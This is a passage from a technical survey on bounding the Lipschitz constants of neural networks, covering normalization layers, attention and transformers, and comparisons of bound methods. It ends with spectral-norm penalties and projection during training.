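RMS normalization does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The same derivation with $P$ replaced by the identity gives the same bound, which the layer reaches at $x=0$. Without $\varepsilon$, neither layer would be Lipschitz. For example, layer normalization would send $(t,-t)$ to $(1,-1)$ for every positive $t$ and to $(-1,1)$ for every negative $t$, so its output would jump at $t=0$.

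Several published constants are looser. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) has an extra factor of $1+1/\sqrt d$, which raises the bound from 316 to 326 for 1,024 entries. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) describes its own bound for layer normalization as loose. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) bounds each squared entry of the RMS normalization Jacobian by $2/\varepsilon$. Summing these bounds over a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix and taking the square root gives a norm bound of about 458,000, which is so large because every entry gets the same limit even though most are tiny.

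Even the exact constant is far above the Jacobian norm at ordinary inputs, which is at most $1/\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $x$. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares the inputs (1, 2, 3), (10, 20, 30) and (100, 100, 100). The first two have almost the same output, but their Jacobian norms are 1.22 and 0.12. The entries of the third are all equal, and its Jacobian norm is 316, the maximum. The Jacobian norm is within a factor of two of this maximum only when the standard deviation is below about 0.0055. When the standard deviation is near 1, the Jacobian norm is also near 1.

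The norm product must still use 316, because a global bound covers inputs with no spread. The product also grows with weight scaling that normalization would cancel. Multiplying the preceding weight matrix by 10 makes the product ten times larger but barely changes the normalized output at ordinary inputs. In a transformer block with two normalization layers in sequence, the constant is squared, as in the bound from *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025). With a constant of 316, normalization alone multiplies the bound by about 100,000 per block.

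A local bound can avoid most of this. If the entries of $x$ have standard deviation $s$, then after a perturbation of Euclidean length at most $r$, their standard deviation is still at least $s-r/\sqrt d$. With 1,024 entries, $s=1$ and $r=8$, this is 0.75, so the layer's local constant is at most 1.33 times the largest gain. Inside a network, $r$ can be calculated by multiplying the size of the input perturbation by the Lipschitz bound of the earlier layers.

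## Can attention and whole transformers be bounded layer by layer?

A transformer alternates two kinds of blocks. One is a small network of two weight matrices with an activation between them, and we can bound its Lipschitz constant by multiplying norms as before. The other is attention, which in its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant. To bound a transformer layer by layer, we therefore have to restrict the inputs to attention or change how attention works.

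### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

The input is a list of vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, called tokens, which stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. Dot-product self-attention gives each pair of tokens a score,

$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top A\,x_j,\qquad A=\frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt k}.$$

The vectors $W_Qx_i$, $W_Kx_j$ and $W_Vx_j$ are called the query, key and value, and $k$ is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

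$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_jp_{ij}W_Vx_j.$$

A layer usually runs several such heads in parallel and combines their outputs linearly.

With three one-number tokens, $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and all the learned weights set to 1, the first token has a score of 0 with every token, so its output is the plain average, 0. If $t=100$ and the first token moves to 0.1, its scores with the other two become 10 and −10. Almost all the attention weight shifts to the token at 100, and the output jumps from 0 to almost 100.

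The slope of the first output at the starting point is $\frac13+\frac23t^2$, which is 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. The second term is the variance of the three tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves the general result the same way. When one token is zero, part of the Jacobian is proportional to the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't change this. The variance argument is a proof because it gives the actual slope. Luo and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that the known upper bounds grow with the input, which doesn't prove it because those bounds could be loose.

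### Softmax has constant 1/2

The softmax isn't responsible for this unbounded growth. If its output is $p$, its Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to

$$p_i(1-p_i)+p_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_j=2p_i(1-p_i)\le\tfrac12,$$

so the ℓ∞ constant is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same limit holds in ℓ1. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, extends it to every ℓp norm with the inequality

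$$\|M\|_p\le\|M\|_1^{1/p}\,\|M\|_\infty^{1-1/p}.$$

No constant smaller than 1/2 works. With two equal scores, the Jacobian has entries of 1/4 and −1/4 and a norm of 1/2. With more than two scores, the norm approaches 1/2 as two weights approach 1/2 and the rest approach zero. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary, and one used 1/4, which is too small.

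A related bound is more useful for attention, because changes in all the weights add up in the output. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the sum of the absolute changes in the weights is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. The sum is therefore at most the largest absolute change in any score.

### Keeping the tokens in a ball

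If every token has length at most $R$, the scores and values are bounded and attention has a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove a bound that grows with $\sqrt n$, which Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, write out as

$$L\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

It measures the Euclidean length of all the tokens together, and it also holds for masked attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give a simpler version that is about 1.2 to 1.7 times smaller:

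$$L\le\|W_V\|\sqrt n\,\big(1+2R^2\|A\|\big).$$

To see why this holds, we can follow a change in the tokens through the values, queries and keys separately.

- With the weights fixed, the changed values pass through the matrix of attention weights, whose norm is at most $\sqrt n$. It reaches $\sqrt n$ when every token attends only to the same token, because moving that token moves all $n$ outputs.
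- A changed query affects only its own token's output. This contributes at most $R^2\|A\|$, since the variance of tokens in the ball is at most $R^2$.
- A changed key can affect every output, which contributes at most $\sqrt n\,R^2\|A\|$.

Adding the three and multiplying by $\|W_V\|$ gives a total that is never above the bound.

The growth with $\sqrt n$ is real up to a sequence length that can be exponential in $R^2$. For longer sequences, a bound that doesn't depend on length is better:

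$$L\le\|W_V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

If both matrix norms are 1, this bound becomes the smaller of the two at about 97 tokens for $R=1$ and about 18.5 million tokens for $R=2$. Castin and colleagues show that any bound covering all sequence lengths must grow exponentially with $R^2$.

Typical inputs are much less sensitive. Castin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of tokens $n$ and very large $R$, the local constant is at most a multiple of $\sqrt n$ that doesn't depend on $R$, except on a set of inputs with measure zero. At most inputs, large scores put nearly all of a token's weight on one other token, and a small change in the input doesn't alter which token that is. On ordinary text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, they found that the constant grew like $n^{1/4}$, so it roughly doubled when the text was 16 times longer. On inputs they constructed to be sensitive,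 it grew like $\sqrt n$.

In practice, a normalization layer usually keeps the tokens in a ball. With gains of 1, layer normalization limits a token with $d$ entries to length $\sqrt d$. If the normalization includes a positive $\varepsilon$, the normalization and attention layers together have a finite global constant, but the bound is large. For 1,024 tokens with 768 entries each and $\|A\|=\|W_V\|=1$, the attention bound is about 49,000. Multiplying this by the normalization layer's constant of 316 gives 15 million, and twelve such pairs in a row give about $10^{86}$.

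### Changing the attention

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* replaces the dot product with a distance. In this L2 attention, the weight between two tokens is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|W_Qx_i-W_Kx_j\|^2}{\sqrt k}\Big),$$

and the query and key matrices must be equal. A token's distance to itself is then zero, so a token far from all the others attends almost entirely to itself. In the three-token example with $t=10$, the slope falls from 67 to almost exactly 1.

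The worst case is many tokens at a moderate distance. Suppose the other $n-1$ tokens all have squared distance $c$ from a token, in units of $\sqrt k$. The average squared distance under the attention weights is

$$\frac{(n-1)\,c\,e^{-c}}{1+(n-1)e^{-c}},$$

and its largest value over all $c$ is the number $z$ that solves $ze^{z+1}=n-1$. This is 4.4 for 1,024 tokens and only 10.5 for a million. The published ℓ∞ bound is built on this number and grows about as fast as $\ln n$. The Euclidean bound grows about as fast as $\sqrt n\ln n$. If the query and key matrices can differ, a token may be far from its own key too, and the constant can again be infinite.

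Cosine attention instead scales every query and key to length 1, so the scores stay between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ for a chosen $\tau$. This alone doesn't give a finite constant, because a small change in the attention weights can still change the output a lot if the values are large. In the three-token example, the slope now grows in proportion to $t$ instead of $t^2$. The values must also be bounded, and the scaling needs a positive $\varepsilon$ for the same reason as layer normalization. The 2023 transformer LipsFormer uses cosine attention, but Newhouse and colleagues report that its official code sets $\varepsilon=0$, which may rule out a finite bound. With $\varepsilon>0$, the published bound contains $n^2/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Nair used the softmax constant of 1/2 to halve the bound's query and key terms.

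### Using the attention weights at an input

The ball bound assumes that the softmax is as sensitive as possible, but it often isn't. Yudin and colleagues bound the Jacobian of a head at a particular input by

$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big\|\Big),$$

where $X$ is the matrix of tokens, $P$ the matrix of attention weights and $p_i$ its $i$-th row. The last factor is the norm of the softmax Jacobian. If $a$ and $b$ are the two largest weights in a row, that row's softmax Jacobian has norm at most $a(1-a+b)$. This is 0.01 for equal weights on 100 tokens and about 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. It reaches 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally. Attention is therefore least sensitive when it is either spread evenly or concentrated on one token.

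For the three-token example with $t=10$, this bound is 134, while the Jacobian norm is 67 and the simpler ball bound is 348. On a large vision transformer with 196 image patches per input, Yudin and colleagues found that their bound was smaller than the earlier ones in every layer and head. But their bound can grow faster with $n$ than the ball bound, because $\|X\|^2$ may grow in proportion to $n$.

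The bound holds at only one input, but a certificate needs the largest value over a whole region, where the attention weights may shift from one token to an even split between two. Yudin and colleagues instead use the bound as a training penalty that pushes attention away from such splits. On the CIFAR-100 image set, one version of the penalty raised accuracy under a standard attack from 27.5 to 32.6 percent but lowered accuracy without an attack from 91.1 to 88.8 percent. Under a stronger attack, accuracy rose only from 2.1 to 3.6 percent.

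### Certifying one head over a region

Ataei bounds how far an attention head's output can move in a chosen direction when its tokens vary within given sets. If the query token is fixed, computing the exact worst case takes polynomial time for common sets such as boxes and ellipsoids. If the query and a key both vary in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values. The difficulty comes from the product of query and key, since when the scores themselves vary in a box and the values are fixed, the worst case is easy to find by sorting.

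The simpler of Ataei's two certificates computes a range for each score, then combines the worst weights those ranges allow with the worst values. Because the same tokens determine both, a change that makes a value worse might also reduce its weight, which the certificate ignores. The resulting error and the output's movement both shrink in proportion to the perturbation, so the certificate can overestimate the movement by a fixed fraction however small the perturbation is.

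The second certificate is a semidefinite program. It adds variables for the products of weights and token changes, and constraints that represent the exponential in the softmax. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, so its relative error approaches zero as the region shrinks.

Ataei tested both on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and compared them with CROWN, which carries linear upper and lower bounds through one operation at a time. The table gives the median overestimate as a percentage of the output's full range of movement. Perturbation sizes are relative to each token's length.

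| Perturbation | CROWN | Simple certificate | Semidefinite certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The semidefinite certificate was tighter than CROWN in every case, but it took a median of 22 seconds per case, compared with about 0.02 seconds for CROWN. The certificate covers one attention head and applies to perturbations of the tokens after normalization, so it doesn't yet bound a whole transformer.

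Ataei also explains why bounding one operation at a time is loose. To bound the nonlinear part of a block's response, such a method adds up each operation's worst case, even when no single input attains them all. On blocks of GPT-2, this made CROWN's bound on that part about two orders of magnitude too large. The norm product is loose for a similar reason, but it multiplies the worst cases instead of adding them.

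### Assembling a bound for a whole transformer

Newhouse and colleagues built transformers for which the layer-by-layer calculation always gives a finite bound. They removed the normalization layers, used the weighted residual blocks described earlier, and divided GELU by 1.1289 to make it 1-Lipschitz. They also divided the attention scores by $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$ and capped the RMS operator norm of every weight matrix during training.

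They measure a change by the largest RMS norm of the change to any one token, which avoids the factor of $\sqrt n$. Let $q$, $k_*$ and $v$ be the largest RMS norms of any query, key and value. When these vectors change by at most $\Delta q$, $\Delta k$ and $\Delta v$ in RMS norm, no score changes by more than $k_*\Delta q+q\,\Delta k$ to first order, so neither does the sum of the absolute changes in a token's weights. The attention output therefore moves by at most

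$$\Delta v+v\,(k_*\Delta q+q\,\Delta k).$$

If $q$, $k_*$ and $v$ are all at most 1, this is at most $\Delta v+\Delta q+\Delta k$. Dividing the output by 3 makes the layer 1-Lipschitz when its weight norms are also at most 1.

The attention bound depends on the size of the queries, keys and values, so the program first tracks an upper limit on the tokens' RMS norms through the network. This limit starts at 1 because the input embeddings have RMS norm at most 1. The program then multiplies the Lipschitz bounds of the weighted residual blocks. If every weight norm is at most 1, neither the tokens' norms nor the Lipschitz bound grows with depth.

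The published rule for the two-matrix blocks divides their Lipschitz bound by 1.1289, although the rescaled GELU already has constant 1. If the code does the same, the reported bounds are too small, by about 6 percent for twelve such blocks with weight norms of 1 and by up to a factor of 4.3 with larger norms. One method for capping the norms let them exceed the cap by about 10 percent, so a bound computed from the caps would also be too small.

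### The trained models

The first test used a transformer with 2 million parameters that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached 60 percent accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been tuned carefully. Allowing a bound of about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20.

Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. The last column shows the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

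| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Norms capped at 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Norms capped at 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, adapted | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

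The model with a bound of 10 correctly predicted just over half as many tokens as the baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. Without caps or normalization layers, training failed.

The LipsFormer figure may be too low. In Nair's version of the formula, $n$ is the number of tokens, but Newhouse and colleagues set it to 128, the number of entries in each head's queries. Sequences longer than 128 tokens would give a larger bound.

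### What a bound of $10^{264}$ means

The bound is useless as a robustness guarantee. It ensures that the output changes by less than 1 in RMS norm only if the input perturbation is smaller than $10^{-264}$, while the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$.

Most of the exponent comes from attention. With every weight norm set to its cap of 16, the rules above give a bound of about $10^{274}$ for twelve pairs of blocks, close to the published figure. Each pair multiplies the limit on the tokens' norms by about 47, and each attention layer's Lipschitz bound contains the square of that limit. These squares account for about 221 of the 274 orders of magnitude. The exponent therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, whereas in an ordinary norm product it grows in proportion to depth.

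The limit on the tokens' norms is itself extremely loose. By the last block it is about $10^{20}$, but the largest activation Newhouse and colleagues measured was 160. On ordinary text, the network stays far from the worst case the calculation assumes.

This doesn't show that the true constant is small, because a function can have small outputs and still be steep. Jacobian norms would give a lower bound on the constant, but the reported experiments on these transformers don't include them. The results also don't show that an accurate language model needs a large Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter ways of combining the layers to future work, so a much smaller bound may be provable for the same weights.

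## How much tighter are the refinements on the same networks?

The gains described so far come from different networks and norms, so we can't tell from them which refinement is tightest. A few experiments compute several bounds on the same networks. Pintore and Després compared five global bounds on random, hand-built and trained networks. Later tests also include semidefinite programs, deeper networks and exact Lipschitz constants.

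### A thousand random networks

The table shows the bounds in ℓ∞, as percentages of the norm product, for the 1,000 random networks on which Pintore and Després could try every mask.

| Bound | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-masks | 14% | 6% | 28% |
| Combined (grouping and absolute values) | 29% | 16% | 46% |
| SeqLip | 33% | 16% | 68% |
| Averaged-operator | 45% | 37% | 58% |
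| Absolute-value | 55% | 29% | 80% |

This design shows how close each bound comes to the all-masks bound, but not how far the all-masks bound is above the true constant. It also can't show what happens with more layers or after training. Because the network has only two activation layers, the averaged-operator bound could never fall below 25 percent.

Scaman and Virmaux designed SeqLip for the Euclidean norm. In ℓ∞, the matrices of singular vectors no longer preserve length, so Pintore and Després keep the first and last weight matrices whole. Their version gives a valid upper bound, but it can exceed the norm product. Suppose the first and last layers are the identity and the middle matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The ℓ∞ norm product is 3, but SeqLip gives $3+\sqrt3\approx4.7$, because splitting the middle matrix into two factors increases the product of the norms. SeqLip never exceeded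 the norm product in the 1,000 random networks.

### Networks that approximate x² and xy

The tent-based networks for $x^2$ are better for studying depth, because we know their true constant. With $h$ hidden layers it is $2-2^{-h}$. These are the ℓ∞ bounds with the original tent weights:

| Hidden layers | True constant | Norm product | Averaged-operator | SeqLip | Absolute-value | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
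| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 9 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 33 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 4 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 129 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 513 | 30.8 | 24.7 | 6 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2,049 | 66.0 | 49.2 | 7 | 1.98 |

SeqLip and the averaged-operator bound roughly double with each layer, while the absolute-value bound grows by only 1. It grows by 1 because the term with $r$ composed tents has a coefficient of $1/4^r$, and the absolute path products through those tents add up to $4^r$. Grouping layers halves the contribution of every tent, so the term contributes $1/2^r$ instead. The combined bound is therefore $1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1{2^h}=2-2^{-h}$, which is the true constant.

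If we write the tent as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$ instead, the network computes the same function between 0 and 1, but the absolute path products through one tent add up to 6. The absolute-value bound becomes $1+1.5+1.5^2+\cdots+1.5^h$. With six hidden layers, this is about 32 instead of 7. Grouping reduces the 6 to an average of 4, so the combined bound is at most $h+1$.

The combined bound does much worse on networks that approximate $xy$ for inputs between −1 and 1. In ℓ∞, the function $xy$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 on this square, because its gradient is $(y,x)$. Pintore and Després built ReLU networks for it by repeatedly composing a map of two variables, much as the $x^2$ networks compose tent functions. Every bound they computed, including the combined one, grew exponentially with depth. They could not compute SeqLip because some layers had 33 or more neurons.

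They also tried two ways of writing the pyramid-shaped functions that make up these networks. A symmetric version needed up to 42 neurons per layer instead of 33, but its bounds for the same target function were smaller and grew more slowly.

### Convolutional networks trained on digits

Pintore and Després also trained three small convolutional networks on MNIST, each with two convolution-and-pooling stages followed by two dense layers. The true constants are unknown, so the experiment can only compare the bounds with one another. The bounds in the table use the implicit treatment of max pooling, and the networks were trained without weight decay, which penalizes the squared weights.

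| Pooling and filters | ℓ1 norm product | ℓ1 combined | ℓ∞ norm product | ℓ∞ combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average then max, 5 and 10 filters | 2,172 | 235 | 76,020 | 8,197 |
| Max twice, 5 and 10 filters | 8,916 | 995 | 392,500 | 33,280 |
| Max twice, 10 and 20 filters | 13,480 | 1,216 | 638,800 | 38,320 |

The combined bound is 9 to 17 times smaller than the norm product. The averaged-operator bound is 5 to 6 times smaller, and the absolute-value bound is 2 to 4 times smaller.

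The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ values bound different constants, so the ℓ1 values aren't tighter just because they are smaller. Converting an ℓ1 bound to ℓ∞ multiplies it by up to 784, the number of pixels. At that factor, the 995 in the table would become about 780,000, far above the direct ℓ∞ bound of 33,280.

Replacing average pooling with max pooling makes the bounds 4 to 5 times larger in both norms. In ℓ1, the increase reflects a real difference between the two kinds of pooling. But in ℓ∞ the two have the same true constant, so most of the increase probably comes from the implicit treatment's overestimate. With the explicit treatment, the smaller network with two max-pooling layers has a combined bound of 17.5 million, 45 times the implicit norm product.

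Weight decay reduced the bounds more than any refinement did. These are the ℓ∞ results for the same network with the implicit treatment, and the accuracy ranges cover all three networks.

| Weight decay | Norm product | Combined | Improvement | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 392,500 | 33,280 | 11.8 | 97–98% |
| 0.001 | 84,090 | 10,890 | 7.7 | 97–98% |
| 0.01 | 11,510 | 2,294 | 5.0 | 95–97% |

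With the strongest weight decay, even the norm product is only about a third of the combined bound obtained without weight decay. The refinement also helps less when the weights are smaller, so it may help other networks less than it helps an unregularized one.

### Small trained networks with exact constants

For very small networks, we can replace the all-masks bound with the true constant. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes it by branch and bound. It divides the input space into regions and stops splitting a region once the network is linear there or the region can't contain the largest Jacobian norm. It handles any piecewise-linear activation, including MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs.

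The networks below predict the age of shellfish, the quality of wine and the demand for rental bikes. All values use the Euclidean norm.

| Data and activation | Hidden neurons | True constant | Norm product | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish, ReLU | 32 | 11.21 | 14.27 | 1.3 times |
| Shellfish, MaxMin | 32 | 4.49 | 10.41 | 2.3 times |
| Wine, ReLU | 24 | 1.74 | 5.86 | 3.4 times |
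| Wine, MaxMin | 24 | 2.79 | 3.78 | 1.4 times |
| Bikes, ReLU | 44 | 10,802 | 30,848 | 2.9 times |

On the ReLU shellfish network, no refinement could tighten the norm product by more than a factor of 1.3. With one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP's bound was within 6 percent of the true constant on both wine networks, but almost twice the true constant on the MaxMin shellfish network.

Exact values can also show that a claimed bound is false. LipSDP's "network" variant, which couples the multipliers and is invalid, returned 1.30 for the ReLU wine network, below the true constant of 1.74. A search over sample points had already found a gradient norm of 1.68. On the bike network, the same variant returned 5,895, about half the true constant.

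### Why gains on small networks don't carry over

Xu and Sivaranjani compared 13 methods in the Euclidean norm on random networks, in tests separate from their 2024 experiments. The networks in this table have 10 ReLUs per hidden layer, and each row gives the results for one network.

| Layers | Norm product | Averaged-operator | SeqLip | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
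| 5 | 21.0 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 106 | 13.0 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 1,530 | 103 | 91 | 72 | 28 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 564,727 | timed out | 2,206 | 2,235 | 239 | 26 |

LipSDP-Neuron's bound is 4 times tighter than the norm product with five layers and about 21,500 times tighter with 25, so the improvement on a shallow network is a poor guide to the improvement on a deep one. The differences between refinements also grow with depth. SeqLip's bound is less than twice as large as LipSDP-Neuron's at five layers but 84 times as large at 25.

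How the random weights are drawn also matters. In the 2024 tests, the LipSDP-Neuron bound was 76.5 percent of the norm product for 20 layers of 80 neurons, but in the newer tests it was 0.06 percent for 20 layers of 60 neurons. The small difference in width can't plausibly explain this gap, which fits the earlier suspicion that the 2024 weights had a nonzero mean.

Conclusions about which methods are nearly equivalent can change for the same reason. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE as nearly as tight as LipSDP, which matches the 2024 results, but on the newer 25-layer networks, ECLipsE's bounds were 4 to 9 times larger.

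The tightest methods also become impractical as networks grow. SeqLip finished within ten minutes for 10 neurons per layer but not for 20, even with only five layers. The averaged-operator bound timed out at 20 layers, but this was probably avoidable. Its run time rose 50-fold between 15 and 20 layers, which suggests that the program summed exponentially many terms instead of using the recursion.

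For networks of 30 to 70 layers, Xu and Sivaranjani split LipSDP into ten-layer blocks. We can estimate how much this loosens the bound by comparing it with GLipSDP, which treats the whole network at once and matched LipSDP-Neuron on all 20 smaller networks. With 60 neurons per layer, the block bound was 2.2 times the GLipSDP bound for three blocks and 8.8 times for seven. Each cut therefore multiplied the bound by about 1.45, compared with 2 in the tent networks.

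### Which rankings are theorems?

For plain networks with activation slopes between 0 and 1, these Euclidean bounds always come in the same order:

$$\text{all-masks}\le\text{LipSDP-Neuron}\le\text{LipSDP-Layer}\le\text{averaged-operator}\le\text{norm product}.$$

ECLipsE can't be tighter than LipSDP-Neuron, and ECLipsE-Fast can't be tighter than LipSDP-Layer, because each LipSDP variant searches over all the multipliers that the corresponding ECLipsE variant could choose. In the Euclidean norm, SeqLip lies between the all-masks bound and the norm product. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the combined bound is never larger than either the averaged-operator bound or the absolute-value bound.

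These theorems don't establish whether SeqLip or the averaged-operator bound is smaller, and in the $x^2$ table the order changes between two and three hidden layers. ECLipsE-Fast gave a smaller bound than the averaged-operator method on all 12 random networks where both finished, but a larger one on the tent networks. The combined bound was smaller than SeqLip on average over the 1,000 random networks, but SeqLip was smaller on at least one, because its lowest value was 15.97 percent of the norm product and the combined bound's was 16.04 percent.

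### Costs and guarantees

The table below assumes $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons. "Upper" means a guaranteed upper bound, provided that the method computes any norms and optimal values it uses exactly or bounds them from above. The last column gives a large example from the experiments discussed so far.

| Method | Computation | Guarantee | Norms | Large example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | $n+1$ norms | Upper, global | any ℓp | ResNet50 |
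| Absolute-value | one forward pass in ℓ∞ | Upper, global | ℓ1, ℓ∞; often loose in ℓ2 | ResNet18 |
| Averaged-operator, LipLT | about $n^2/2$ norms | Upper, global | any ℓp | 10-layer convolutional network |
| Combined | about $n^2/2$ matrix products if averaged first | Upper, global | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | digit classifier with 10 and 20 filters |
| All-masks | $2^{nm}$ norms | Upper, global | any ℓp | 16 hidden neurons |
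| SeqLip | $n2^m$ norms | Upper, global | any ℓp; at most the norm product in ℓ2 | 9 hidden layers of 20 |
| Greedy SeqLip | singular vectors and local search | None | ℓ2 | AlexNet |
| HiQ-Lip | heuristic search over signs | None from the search alone | ℓ∞ | 256 hidden neurons |
| Relaxation by Wang and colleagues | semidefinite program | Upper, global | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 25 layers of 60 |
| LipSDP | order $n^4m^4$ | Upper, global, with diagonal multipliers | ℓ2 | 20 layers of 80 |
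| LipSDP in blocks | one program per block | Upper, global | ℓ2 | 70 layers of 120 |
| ECLipsE | order $nm^4$ | Upper, global | ℓ2 | 50 layers of 200 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | order $nm^3$ | Upper, global | ℓ2 | 50 layers of 1,000 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | linear in depth | Upper, local | ℓ2 | 70 layers of 120 |
| Fast-Lip | interval products | Upper, local | any ℓp | hidden layers of 1,024 |
| RecurJac | recursive interval bounds | Upper, local or global | any ℓp | 10-layer CIFAR-10 network |
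| Bound propagation by Shi and colleagues | linear bounds, optional branching | Upper, local | ℓ∞ | convolutional networks |
| LipMIP | exponential in the worst case | Exact, local | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | three small hidden layers |
| ExLipBaB | exponential in the worst case | Exact, local or global | any ℓp | 48 hidden neurons |

Exact methods can be slow even on tiny networks. The exact computation took 11 hours on Splittgerber's bike network, which has 44 hidden neurons. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes CLEVER, which works on large networks. It samples gradient norms near an input and fits a distribution to the largest ones. The resulting estimate is often close to the local constant, but it comes with no guarantee.

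## What happens when the norm product is penalized or fixed during training?

Controlling the layer norms during training can also keep the finished network's norm product small. But limiting the product is stricter than limiting the true Lipschitz constant to the same value, so it can prevent a network from learning functions whose true constant is small.

### The gradient of a spectral norm

Training changes weights by gradient descent, so penalizing a spectral norm requires its gradient. The norm of a weight matrix $W$ is

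$$\sigma(W)=\max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1}u^\top Wv,$$

and the first left and right singular vectors, $u_1$ and $v_1$, attain the maximum. If $W$ changes by a small amount $\Delta W$, the value at these two vectors changes by $u_1^\top\Delta W\,v_1$. The best vectors also shift slightly, but at a maximum a small shift has no first-order effect. Therefore

$$\nabla\sigma=u_1v_1^\top,\qquad\nabla\,\tfrac12\sigma^2=\sigma\,u_1v_1^\top.$$

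The largest singular value must be strictly larger than the second, because otherwise the top singular vectors aren't unique.

### Penalty, normalization and projection

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add the penalty $\frac\lambda2\sum_k\sigma(W_k)^2$ to the training loss. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss gradient $G$, the update for each layer is

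$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,(G+\lambda\sigma u_1v_1^\top).$$

One round of power iteration per update estimates $\sigma$, $u_1$ and $v_1$. The program reuses each layer's vector in the next update, so the estimate can track the weights as they slowly change.

In a ReLU network, the penalty on the sum of squared norms is closely linked to the product of norms in the bound, because we can rescale whole layers without changing the function. For a given norm product $P$, the sum of squares is smallest when all $K$ norms are equal, and the penalty is then $\frac{\lambda K}2P^{2/K}$.

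Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its estimated norm, so the network computes with $\bar W=W/\sigma(W)$ and the norm product is 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, differentiate the quotient to get the update

$$W\leftarrow W-\frac\eta\sigma\big(\bar G-\langle\bar G,\bar W\rangle\,u_1v_1^\top\big).$$

Here $\bar G$ is the loss gradient with respect to $\bar W$, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices. The second term acts like a penalty on the top singular direction whose strength depends on the data.

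Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then rescales any matrix whose norm exceeds a cap $c$:

$$W\leftarrow\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|/c)}.$$

Gouk, Frank and colleagues apply this rule with the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018). They also apply it to batch normalization layers, because a large gain there would undo the cap on the other layers' norms.

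The earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. The table shows how each rule changes them when the loss gradient is zero, and includes weight decay for comparison.

| Rule | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spectral-norm penalty, $\eta\lambda=0.1$ | 2.7 and 1 |
| Weight decay, $\eta\lambda=0.1$ | 2.7 and 0.9 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 and 0.33 |
| Projection with a cap of 2 | 2 and 0.67 |

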